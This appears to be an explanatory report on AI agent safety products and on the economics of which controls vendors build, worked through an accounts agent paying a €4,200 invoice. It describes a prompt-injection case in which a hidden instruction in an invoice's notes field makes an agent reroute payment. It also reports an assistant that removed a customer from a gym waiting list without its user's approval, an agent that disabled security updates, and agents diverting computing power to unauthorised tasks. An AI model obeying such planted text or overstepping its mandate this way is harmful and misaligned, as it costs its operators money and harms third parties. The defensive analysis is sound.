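# How vendor market categories shape which AI agent safety controls get built

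## AI agents and the products sold to keep them safe

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, over several steps and with limited human input. For example, an agent can find an invoice, enter it in the accounts and pay it, whereas a chatbot can only explain how. Companies now use agents in customer support, programming, procurement and bookkeeping. The access agents need for this work also lets them send money to the wrong account or delete the wrong records. A safety control is any mechanism that prevents, detects, limits or reverses a harmful action by an agent, whether an attacker or the agent's own error caused it.

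Companies mostly buy these controls from vendors, who sell them as guardrails, agent identity, agent frameworks, gateways and observability. Outsiders can learn little from the names, and the products overlap. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one transaction and see where each product could act on it.

### From an email to a bank transfer

Suppose a company's accounts agent reads and pays the invoices that suppliers send by email. A PDF invoice for €4,200 arrives from a printing firm.

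Software of this kind is on sale. According to Forrester's *Top agentic AI use cases for AP automation in 2026*, many organisations already capture invoice data without any staff involvement. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* sets out how an agent inside the accounting program Business Central takes an invoice from the mailbox to a finished entry in the books. That agent stops short of paying: it prepares drafts, and Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* promises that it never posts an invoice without a person's approval. SAP, another maker of business software, advertises an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and initiates the payments. Joined together, the two give a run like this:

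1. A background program notices the email in a shared mailbox and imports the PDF. A guardrail can scan the message at this point, before the model receives any of it.
2. Character-recognition software turns the PDF into text. The agent framework, which is the program that runs the agent, puts that text into the model's input next to the company's instructions. A guardrail can scan the text again here.
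3. The model asks for a search of the supplier list. The accounting system checks the agent's credentials, which an agent identity product manages, and returns the printing firm's record.
4. The model drafts the entry: supplier, amount, account code. The framework can pause and show the draft to a person.
5. The model asks for a payment and names the supplier, the bank account and the amount. The framework can hold the request, a gateway between the agent and the payment system can refuse it, and the payment system checks the credentials once more.
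6. The bank accepts the transfer. A confirmation goes back to the model, which marks the invoice as paid. An observability product has been recording every step since the email came in.

The model produces structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, and ordinary software, not the model, then deals with the bank. Every control that acts before the money moves depends on that separation, because it lets another program inspect the model's request before the software executes it.

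Much of this traffic now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent's side of the connection, the client, requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the inputs. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

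### Attackers and mistakes

The €4,200 can go astray in several ways, and they call for different defences.

*Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a July 2026 article by the payment-check vendor Eftsure, describes an invoice that looks like a genuine one from a printing firm. Its notes field contains a sentence that the agent treats as an instruction to update the supplier's bank account and pay it first. No employee reads the sentence, because the attacker wrote it for the agent. The agent has permission to change supplier records, so it makes the change, and the company learns of the theft when the real printing firm asks for its money. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for hiding instructions in text that a model will read.

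The problem can also arise without an attacker. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of revisions that took effect in July, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again as a new request with a new number. If the payment server had already sent the €4,200 when the connection dropped, the repeated request would look like a new order for €4,200. Engineers guard against this by making an operation idempotent, so that repeating it changes nothing. For example, a server might refuse a second payment against the same invoice number. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published two months before the revision, warned that the protocol does not enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it.

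An agent can also do harm by pursuing its task in a way nobody wanted. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had manipulated a gym's booking system for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. The agency had described this pattern in May in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance it wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one of the guidance's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a reboot. An accounts agent told to clear every invoice by Friday might similarly unblock a supplier that a colleague had blocked on purpose.

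*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates these cases by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. Its example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, shows the recipient whether noise has corrupted it. It is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, since that person can compute a new checksum. To guard against that, the sender needs cryptography and a secret key. By these definitions, the hidden instruction in the invoice is a security problem, while the double payment and the gym booking are safety problems. The categories overlap, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A successful prompt injection is a security breach that ends in a safety failure, and a model that accepts input too readily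 has a safety flaw that invites attack.

If an accounts department's agent pays the same €4,200 invoice twice in a day, a filter that looks for hostile wording won't catch the mistake, because the payment contains none. A cap of €5,000 a day on the payment tool would stop the second payment, whatever the agent's reason for making it. Controls that limit actions work against several causes of harm, while controls that read text tend to work against only one. But limits on actions are blunt, and the same cap would also stop a legitimate €4,200 payment to another supplier that day.

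### Guardrails

A guardrail is a filter that inspects what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks, edits or flags it. The simplest kind applies rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a pattern that recognises card numbers and masks them. The other common kind is a classifier, a smaller model trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text. It scores each new passage, and the guardrail intervenes if the score is above a threshold.

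The Agent Security Index, an online directory of products for securing agents, lists products with a range of controls. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails combine word filters, forbidden topics, masking of personal data, detection of prompt attacks and checks for made-up statements. Microsoft's Prompt Shields look for attacks in what the user types and in documents the model reads, such as the printing firm's PDF. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, lets developers write their own rules about topics, safety and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. Some products now check more than the conversation. Check Point's guardrail, formerly Lakera Guard, also screens tool calls, the tools' responses and the tools' descriptions, since an attacker can plant instructions in any of them.

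In the invoice example, a guardrail is most likely to work at steps 1 and 2. If the notes field tells the reader to disregard earlier instructions and change the account number, a good classifier may catch it. But accounts departments receive "Please note our new bank details" from both real suppliers and fraudsters, and a guardrail that has only the text can't tell whose account it is. A threshold low enough to catch the fraudulent notice will also hold up genuine ones. The guardrail can't catch the double payment either. It must decide quickly, too, because every message passes through it. According to the Agent Security Index, Lasso Security advertises an engine that decides in under five milliseconds, which is too little time to call the printing firm and check the new details.

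Guardrails have mixed origins. They clearly developed in part from content-moderation filters, which Lin and colleagues list among the mechanisms of safety, and their checks for made-up statements are meant to catch the model's own errors. But most product descriptions now list attack detection first, and the buyers are mainly security teams. Cloudflare sells its version as part of its web application firewall, which those teams already run. Developers who adopt an open-source toolkit may never involve the security team.

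### Agent identity

Agent identity means the credentials and permissions that determine what an agent is allowed to access and on whose behalf. Employees have had accounts, passwords and roles for decades. A role might let someone view the purchase ledger but not payroll. Vendors now extend the same controls to agents.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, an administrator creates a blueprint, a template for a type of agent, and each accounts agent the company runs gets its own identity from that template. Microsoft's documentation of blueprints explains that, when the agent needs to act, its software presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra and receives an access token. The agent then presents the token to the accounting system. A well-configured token grants few permissions and expires soon. Permission to read supplier records and create drafts would be enough for steps 3 and 4, and only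 step 5 needs permission to pay. Microsoft says that Entra also logs each sign-in, looks for risky behaviour and accepts agents built on other companies' platforms. If something goes wrong, an administrator can revoke the credentials. The AI Defense Matrix, a chart that sorts controls by what they protect and at what stage, lists credential revocation as its leading response to a misbehaving agent.

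An AI agent can act under its own identity or a person's. Using a person's identity is called delegated authority, and it means the payment system treats the agent's request as if, for example, an accounts clerk had made it. This is convenient but risky, because the clerk probably has more access than the agent needs. Eftsure advises giving each agent a distinct identity with only the access its task requires. Microsoft's payables agent follows that pattern and has its own user account, so the records show which entries it made.

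An identity product observes who is requesting access, to which system, and under what conditions. It can keep the agent out of payroll, but the hidden instruction gets past it because the agent has permission to update supplier records. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action. An agent misused in this way is a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges has tricked into acting for them.

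Narrower permissions help, up to a point. Cisco's product for agents grants access by task instead of through long-lived credentials, and its technology chief Tom Gillis told Kyle Alspach of the trade magazine CRN that the field must move "from access control to action control". Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026*, lists several products designed to do this. However, support for access controls is uneven in the underlying protocols and identity systems. The NSA noted in May that authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and that the protocol relied on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, without setting rules for renewing or revoking them. An extension that lets a company grant access to MCP servers centrally, through its existing identity provider, has since become stable, according to the protocol's blog. In the spring, a post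 on the Microsoft Tech Community still described Entra's access policies for agents as very limited compared with those for people.

These products developed from earlier security products. The teams that manage employee accounts buy them, often through a licence they already hold. For example, Microsoft offers the basic service to every Entra customer but limits conditional access and risk detection for agents to its paid tiers.

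### Agent frameworks

An agent framework is the software that runs the agent's loop. It calls the model, carries out the tool request that comes back, stores the result, and calls the model again. Since every request passes through the loop, a developer can put controls directly into it.

The most familiar control is an approval step. The developer marks certain tools as needing confirmation, and when the model requests one of them, the framework waits for a person to approve the call. The Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* documentation distinguishes this from sandboxing, which limits what a tool can touch, such as files or network addresses, while approval decides whether a particular call runs at all. A sandbox can stop a malicious PDF from running code on the company's server, but it can't stop the accounts agent from sending a wrong payment, because the agent is supposed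 to make bank transfers. A third option is to leave out the dangerous tool. An agent that can only create drafts cannot steal money, even if it reads a malicious document.

Microsoft's payables agent relies heavily on human review. When it finds an unfamiliar supplier, it stops and asks a supervisor. Any supplier record it creates starts out blocked, so no invoice from that supplier can go through until someone unblocks the record. The supervisor's screen shows what the agent extracted and why it proposed each value. Microsoft says some of the review steps should eventually become optional, depending on how the customer configures the agent.

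A framework has more information than any other product in the chain, because the invoice text, the instructions and the earlier steps all pass through its loop. It can hold or refuse any call it handles. Its limits come mostly from the people who build with it and use it. The developer has to decide which tools need confirmation and write the code correctly. In January 2026, the framework maker Agno announced in *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) that its confirmation setting now applied correctly to MCP tools, which implies that for some users it had not. The approver has to check each invoice properly, even after reviewing hundreds that day. A control in one framework also does not cover an agent that the sales department built in another.

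Developers built frameworks primarily to get agents working, rather than to stop attackers or make agents safe. But the frameworks' approval steps and tool limits serve safety quite directly, because they apply whether the model has made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. Engineering teams choose the framework, and many of them pay nothing for it and get the approval step included.

### Gateways

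A gateway is a service that agent traffic to models or tools must pass through, where a company can enforce rules. For the accounts agent, the client sends its `tools/call` to the gateway's address instead of straight to the payment server. The gateway checks who is calling and which tool the call names, then applies a policy to forward, refuse or hold the call. The policy might allow supplier searches, forbid changes to bank details and hold every payment for a person to review. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, a guide from the vendor Permit.io, describes a similar policy for support desks, in which reading a ticket is allowed as low-risk and issuing a refund can trigger stronger checks or human approval.

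The July revision of MCP made this much easier. Clients must now put the request type and tool name in the message headers, which network equipment reads before it opens the contents. The revision also removed sessions, so each request carries everything the gateway needs to evaluate it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, writes that, as a result, rules companies have applied to web traffic for a decade now work on MCP too.

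Headers don't give a gateway everything it needs to check an invoice payment. A developer can arrange for individual inputs to appear in headers, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, excludes decimal numbers. A gateway could read a payment of 420000 cents in a header, but not one of 4200.00 euros. The specification also advises against exposing sensitive values to the network in this way, which probably rules out the supplier's account number. The gateway therefore has to open the message to enforce a rule about who receives the money.

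A gateway that checks Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls evaluates a payment request without the invoice. The request contains a plausible supplier, account and amount. Because MCP no longer links one request to the next, two identical payments of €4,200 would both pass a rule that allows payments under €5,000, unless the gateway's maker has added some memory of earlier calls. The gateway can also check only the traffic that reaches it, and a tool running on the same machine as the agent doesn't have to send anything over the network. Microsoft's payables agent fills in fields on the accounting program's pages as a clerk would, so there may be no MCP calls for the gateway to check.

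Gateways fall on the security side because vendors built them to route traffic and control access. Vendors sell them to security teams and to platform engineers, who run the shared infrastructure that other developers build on. Netskope, one of the companies on Alspach's list, promises security teams that they can see and control all MCP transactions, including those from unauthorised agents.

### Observability

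Observability means recording an agent's steps as traces for debugging, evaluation and audit. A trace is a nested log in which each entry, called a span, records the start, end and some details of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary for these records, defines separate span types for starting an agent and running a tool. The invoice's trace would contain a span for the accounts agent and, inside it, spans for the model calls, the supplier search and the payment. It would also record the model's name and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for). Products such as Honeycomb display the spans as a timeline. MCP's July revision specifies how to carry a trace from client to server, and MCP now recommends OpenTelemetry in place of its own logging feature.

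A trace covers the whole run, which no gateway can do, but it can't block an action. Someone or something has to read the trace and respond, and by then the transfer may be final. The trace may also lack the details an investigator would most want, because the conventions make recording messages optional. If the company left that setting off, the trace of the theft shows that the payment tool ran but not the sentence in the invoice that triggered it.

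TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a company newsletter, argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI can record which version of an agent ran, what went into a tool and what came out, but have no field for who authorised the agent, whether a policy permitted the call or whether a person approved it. It attributes this gap to the conventions being written for a developer looking for bugs rather than for an auditor. That seems fair as a description of the vocabulary, although the conventions were still marked as in development in April 2026, and companies can add their own fields. It also fits the history of observability products, which were first built for debugging. Debugging concerns the software's own faults, so they began as safety products, if only in the everyday sense of getting the program to work. Engineering teams buy them, and compliance teams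 increasingly want the same records as evidence.

Audit also requires a record the agent cannot alter, which a debugging tool may not provide. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and Eftsure advises recording activity at the system boundary so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own reports.

| Product | Where it acts on the invoice | What it can stop | What it misses | Usual buyer | First built for |
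|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Text entering and leaving the model | Recognisable hidden instructions, leaks of personal data | False but ordinary text; duplicate payments | Security | Both: unwanted output and attacks |
| Agent identity | Each request for access | Use of systems outside the agent's role | Misuse of access the agent rightly holds | Identity | Security |
| Agent framework | The loop, before a tool runs | Any call the developer has marked for approval | Agents in other frameworks; careless approvals | Engineering | Neither; its approval steps serve safety |
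| Gateway | Each call between agent and tool | Forbidden tools, payments over a limit | Calls that bypass it; plausible calls with a bad cause | Platform engineering, security | Security |
| Observability | The whole run, during and afterwards | Nothing directly | Message text, unless switched on; who approved a step | Engineering, compliance | Safety, as debugging |

The buyer column is the least certain part of this comparison because vendors rarely publish who approves purchases. The best clues are whom a product page addresses and which licence includes the feature.

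### Market categories

Guardrails, agent identity and the rest are also market categories, which are named classes of product that buyers budget for and analyst firms use to compare vendors. Analyst firms such as Gartner, Forrester and IDC name product markets and advise buyers on vendors. The categories are commercial groupings and need not match how the products work. New ones keep appearing. For example, Gartner uses the name "guardian agents" for products that supervise other AI agents and can block their actions.

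Human approval of tool calls illustrates the mismatch. MCP recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but lets developers decide how. Agno supplies approval in a framework, and TrueFoundry supplies it in a gateway. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) explains that the gateway holds the call and creates a request for a person to decide. Microsoft supplies approval inside an accounting program as a built-in control, meaning one that comes from the same company as the agent. The control's location affects what the approver can see and how many agents it covers. In Microsoft's version, the supervisor can compare the draft with the PDF invoice, while an approver at a gateway may see only a supplier number and an amount. However, the gateway covers every agent whose calls pass through it, while the accounting program covers only one.

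The control that would most reliably have saved the €4,200 is a phone call to the supplier, on a number already on file, to confirm the change of account before paying. This practice is older than any of these products. Microsoft describes such calls as usual and often required by auditors, and says that its agent has no supplier approval of its own and does not yet match invoices to purchase orders or detect anomalies. Accountants interviewed for Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* also want firms to confirm that a supplier is real before anyone enters it in the system. Eftsure promotes independent verification of payees, which it sells, and SAP advertises software that checks bank accounts before payment, but both market to finance departments. The Agent Security Index sorts products into six categories, from prompt-injection firewalls to audit tools, with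 none for payment verification. A security team looking for ways to make an accounts agent safe could search all six and not find the check that best fits this case.

Market categories might explain the absence of payee checks. If security teams hold the budget for agent safety and compare products under headings that come from network and identity security, vendors have good reason to build what fits those headings. The category in which a control is sold might then affect whether anyone builds it and where in the agent system it ends up. Other explanations are also credible. A payee check needs reliable data on who owns which bank account, which security vendors mostly lack, so the absence may reflect only a lack of expertise. The market is also very young. The headers that let a gateway read a tool's name became mandatory only in July 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate attributes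 part of the risk to gaps in security tools and immature standards.

If controls are missing because the protocols are young, they should appear as the protocols settle, roughly in order of how hard they are to build. If they are missing because of vendor market categories, some easy controls, such as refusing to pay the same invoice twice, should stay missing because nobody has a budget for them, while vendors keep refining difficult controls that have a category and a buyer.

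## What economic theory predicts vendors will build

Vendors can leave an easy safety control unbuilt because nobody would make money from it. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European banks, yet suffered much less fraud. Anderson argued that the European banks grew careless because their customers paid for the mistakes. The comparison suggests that spending more on security doesn't help much if the spender has little to lose, although banks in the four countries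 surely differed in other ways too.

### Externalities and network effects

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, compare connecting an insecure computer to the internet with burning coal, since other people bear part of the cost of both. In 2000, attackers were hijacking computers to flood the websites of companies such as Amazon with traffic. In Anderson's retelling, the economist Hal Varian pointed out that year that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but not even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. A company that built the $1 product would have had no customers, even though the product was useful. Externalities can also be benefits. After enough car owners in a city installed Lojack, a theft-prevention system, car theft there fell sharply,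 including for drivers who had never paid for it.

Network effects give vendors a reason to sell a product before securing it. A product has a network effect when each user gains from other people using it, as with telephones. Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and customers find it expensive to switch. These conditions favour a few dominant firms, so vendors race to become one of them. Anderson argues that in such a race it is rational to ship early and get the product right by version three. A new platform also needs developers to write programs for it, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain the weak protection in Windows 95. According to Anderson and Moore, once a vendor's platform has won its market, the vendor adds security designed partly to stop customers from leaving.

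The early history of the Model Context Protocol looks similar. It left authorisation optional, as the NSA noted in May, and spread very quickly among developers. But the protocol was only eighteen months old at the time, and its designers may simply have had other things to build first.

### Lemons and silver bullets

Even a buyer who would bear the whole loss has to be able to recognise a good control. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when buyers can't tell good products from bad. In his model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both would gain from a sale, but only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars of quality 1 or less. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Lowering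 the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price, the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so none sell.

Anderson's own example ends less drastically. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are lemons worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart start by offering $2,000, but no owner of a good car accepts that, so the price falls to $1,000 and only lemons sell.

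Anderson and Moore apply the same reasoning to antivirus software, arguing that users who can't tell which product is better might as well buy the $10 one as the $20 one. A company choosing between two guardrails is in much the same position, because it can compare their prices and response times but not how many hidden instructions each will miss next year. A vendor that spends heavily to halve its misses may therefore be unable to charge more.

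Akerlof listed several institutions that help buyers in such markets, including guarantees, brand names, chain stores and professional licences. Anderson has less faith in certificates. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays for the evaluation and can shop around for the least strict laboratory. Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, cite an analysis by Ben Edelman in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor.

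Akerlof's sellers know which cars are bad. The financial cryptographer Ian Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, doubts that sellers of security know anything of the kind. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it will keep burglars out. Hiring a burglar to test it would reveal little about the next burglar, who will look for whatever gap the first one missed. The alarm's manufacturer has the same problem. Grigg sorts markets by who knows the quality of what is on sale:

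| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Seller knows | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| Seller doesn't know | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the insurer) | "Silver bullets" (security) |

If nobody knows which security products work, buyers need another way to choose. Grigg thinks they mostly try to avoid blame, because the bad publicity after a breach can cost more than the breach itself. Suppose three competing companies each own a different security product, A, B or C. If thieves rob the company that owns A, its rivals can tell their customers that it should have had B or C. Each company is therefore safer from blame if it owns all three. If one company then adds a fourth product, D, the others must either buy D too or persuade everyone that it is useless. Ridiculing D costs less than buying it, so the original three become "best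 practices", and they can stay that way for years whether or not they work.

Market categories could easily influence which agent safety products companies buy. A head of security who has bought a guardrail, an identity product and a gateway can show the board that the company has what its competitors have. A check on who owns the supplier's bank account might prevent more theft, but it wouldn't protect the head of security from blame in the same way. Vendors would then do better to build another guardrail than the check.

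Grigg admits that his evidence is thin. He knew of no research that had tested whether buyers or sellers were informed, and relied on anecdotes. Two years later, *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on his blog Financial Cryptography, discussed a Forrester survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA had commissioned. Nearly all the companies surveyed rated their controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This supports Grigg's view that buyers are uninformed, and suggests that they remain so even after the purchase. By contrast, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a user study that simulates a lemons market for AI systems, assumes that customers learn the quality of a product once they have used it. Grigg conceded that he still had no proof about sellers, and proposed comparing suppliers' claims with their customers'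 incident rates. He doubted that anyone would do this, because security buyers have no powerful independent institution to pay for the research. The Debate Security interviews of 2020 collected opinions about how well security products work, but did not make the comparison Grigg proposed.

Anderson and Moore accept part of Grigg's argument. Security is sometimes "even worse than a lemons market", they write, because the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is either. A vendor that knows its product is secure can offer a guarantee, but if nobody knows, someone has to find out first.

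Both theories probably apply to agents, but to different controls. An accounts department can test a duplicate-payment check by submitting the same invoice twice, and no attacker will adapt to the test. Attackers do adapt to guardrails against prompt injection, so a vendor can measure how its guardrail performs against known attacks but not against new ones. Grigg contrasts Visa, which suffers millions of frauds a year and so has good statistics and can manage the losses, with Barings, the British bank, which had one breach and failed. Silver bullets should therefore be most common among the controls that security teams buy against rare, deliberate attacks, and less common among controls against everyday mistakes.

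### When a vendor will build a control

A simple condition connects these ideas. A vendor builds a control when

n × w × s > c

where n is the number of buyers, w is what each will pay, s is the share of that payment the vendor keeps, and c is the cost of building and running the control.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches similar results with a more elaborate model, in which an AI company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. Either side can pay for more safety training. In general, the AI company does more of this training when the market is larger, when accidents cost the agencies more, and when it has more bargaining power over its fee. It does less when training is expensive.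 These four factors correspond roughly to n, w, s and c.

The most important term is w, because a buyer has no financial reason to pay more for a control than it would save the buyer, even if it would also prevent losses to others. For example, a control might stop a hijacked accounts agent from emailing fake invoices to its company's customers. The numbers that follow for this example are made up.

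- A thousand companies might buy the control, so n is 1,000.
- Without it, each company can expect to lose €200 a year in clean-up costs, and its customers €3,800 a year in payments to the thieves. The control would prevent both losses.
- Resellers take half of the price, so s is 0.5.
- The control costs €1 million a year to build and run.

Each company will pay at most €200, so the vendor would receive 1,000 × €200 × 0.5, or €100,000 a year. That is a tenth of the cost, so no sensible vendor would build the control, even though it would prevent €4 million of losses a year, four times what it costs (not counting the thieves' gains). If a new law made companies refund customers who pay the fake invoices, each company would pay up to €4,000 for the control. The vendor would then receive up to €2 million and would probably build it. The vendor breaks even when w is €2,000, so a law that moved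 about half of the customers' losses onto the companies would be enough.

What a buyer will pay also depends on which department is buying. If the accounts agent pays the printing firm's €4,200 bill twice, the company loses its own money, so there is no externality in the usual sense. But if the finance department bears the loss and the security department holds the agent safety budget, w may be close to zero. Anderson describes a similar split between a manager's interests and the employer's. Managers often buy from big-name suppliers even when they know the products are inferior, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

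Market categories would affect what vendors build by giving a product a budget, which raises w, and putting it in front of buyers who are comparing vendors, which raises n. Software that fails the condition as a product with no category could therefore meet it as a gateway feature.

The condition has some limits. A vendor with one team of engineers will build only the most profitable control, even if others would also make money. Startups sometimes build at a loss because they hope a larger company will buy them, and open-source developers may not need to be paid. So a control that fails the condition might still get built, but it would need some other source of money or effort.

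### Four reasons for a gap

A gap is a control that would reduce harm but that few or no generally available products provide. The condition suggests four commercial reasons for a gap: the victims may not be the buyers, the vendor may be unable to charge for the benefit, the control may hurt the vendor's other sales, or another company may hold the data the control needs.

When the victims are not the buyers, as with the fake invoices, w is too low. *Delegation Rights* (2026) derives a version of this result for agents that operate people's accounts on online platforms. Giving users control over which agents can act for them encourages suppliers to invest in better agents, but suppliers still give only partial weight to third-party risks unless liability rules, certification or payments make up the difference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less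 incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Unlike a double payment, a slow leak of other people's data might be all three.

However, an externality doesn't prove that more of a particular control would be better. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which agents divert computing power to unauthorised tasks, and each firm ignores its own contribution to a risk that all firms share. When all the firms check their agents more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable for the agents, which undoes part of the improvement. Extra checking alone therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off in this model, though they can be better off if all the firms together move a little money from AI capacity into checking.

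A vendor may also be unable to charge for a benefit that people value. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), a seller pays for verification up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it earns. Buyers might avoid mistakes and other sellers might gain from greater trust, but the seller has no reason to count those benefits unless someone pays it for them. Tsoy finds a similar problem in the supply of language models. Safety training by the AI company helps every business that uses its model, and those businesses would collectively pay for more of it. But each negotiates its own fee, and the AI company keeps only part of the gain. A standard way to prevent agents from making repeated payments would also be hard to charge for, because every rival could use it once one vendor published it.

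Some controls would reduce the vendor's other sales, which in effect adds to c. Companies that sell spam filters have a similar conflict of interest. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson estimates that Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. Anderson concludes that the money would be better spent on arresting the spammers, but adds that the companies selling spam filters disagree and have a lot of lobbying power. Similarly, a company that charges for each action an agent takes has little reason to sell a control that makes agents act less often. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that AI companies may avoid studying or publicising problems that would put customers off their products. It infers this mainly from the companies'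 incentives and from lawsuits against them, so the claim is tentative.

Finally, the vendor may lack the necessary data. A company that sells gateways, for example, doesn't know who owns a bank account, though the bank does. Anderson and Moore describe the same problem in police work. Mobile phone makers preferred proprietary interfaces, which made data hard to recover from their handsets, and recovery tools existed only for the most common models. Presumably the rest had too few users to justify the effort. Even if demand stayed the same, this kind of gap could close quickly if the company with the data agreed to share it or a regulator required it to.

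### Where competition works

The same theory predicts that vendors will supply many useful controls. They should do so when the buyer bears the loss, can judge the product, and benefits without waiting for others to adopt it. Anderson and Moore explain that SSH and IPsec, two protocols that protect network connections, spread widely because a firm could install either one and benefit immediately, whereas more secure versions of the internet's address and routing systems were of little use until many others had switched. Many failures of an accounts agent cost the company its own money, so competition should produce decent controls for them.

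There is some evidence that competition affects security in practice. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws shared by several software vendors. They found that both rivals with the same flaw and vendors in other markets affected how long a vendor took to release a fix. In Tsoy's model, competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. But industry profit is an undemanding standard, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks. Stronger competition can also reduce safety investment in the model by leaving businesses with less profit to invest.

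Other results are less favourable. Anderson reports 2012 research that found significantly worse information security in American cities with competing hospital groups than in cities where one group had a monopoly. *Economics of Malware*, an OECD working paper based on fieldwork with internet providers, software vendors and other companies, found that some market incentives improved security and others produced significant externalities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected the fear of losing users' trust to strengthen companies' incentives in the long run, but noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

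### A young market or a hard problem

Two other explanations would leave the same controls missing. One is that the market is young. Few companies have run agents for long, so n is small, and vendors may be waiting for it to grow. The other is technical difficulty. Nobody may know how to build the control, or c may be so high that no realistic number of buyers could cover it. A list of missing products can't distinguish these from the four commercial reasons, but other evidence could:

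| Why the control is missing | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The victims are not the buyers | Vendors start selling it after liability moves to the buyer | Buyers already bear the loss and hold the budget |
| The vendor can't charge for the benefit | Only public bodies, charities or volunteers supply it | Vendors sell it profitably on its own |
| It would hurt the vendor's other sales | Independent companies sell it and the affected vendors don't | The affected vendors include it as standard |
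| Another company holds the data | It appears soon after access opens | Vendors that have the data don't build it either |
| The market is young | It appears as more companies use agents, with no change in rules or budgets | It stays missing for years while vendors refine similar products |
| It is technically hard | Well-funded attempts fail | A working version exists in a laboratory or inside a company, and nobody sells it |

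The most convincing evidence would come from a case where incentives changed but the technology didn't, as in Anderson's comparison of banks. Without such a case, the best guide is often whether anyone has already made the control work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives. This counts against technical difficulty as a general explanation, but it is a broad judgement about how AI developers behave, and any particular control might still be hard to build.

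Testing the young-market explanation takes time, and a prediction made in advance helps. Delaney and Guest (2024) made one for research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered the companies' incentives to work on each topic. In three areas, including multi-agent safety (the risks of AI systems interacting with one another), they found few or no papers and did not expect the incentive to become much stronger. If the companies have since taken up these areas without outside pressure, the market's youth was probably the better explanation.

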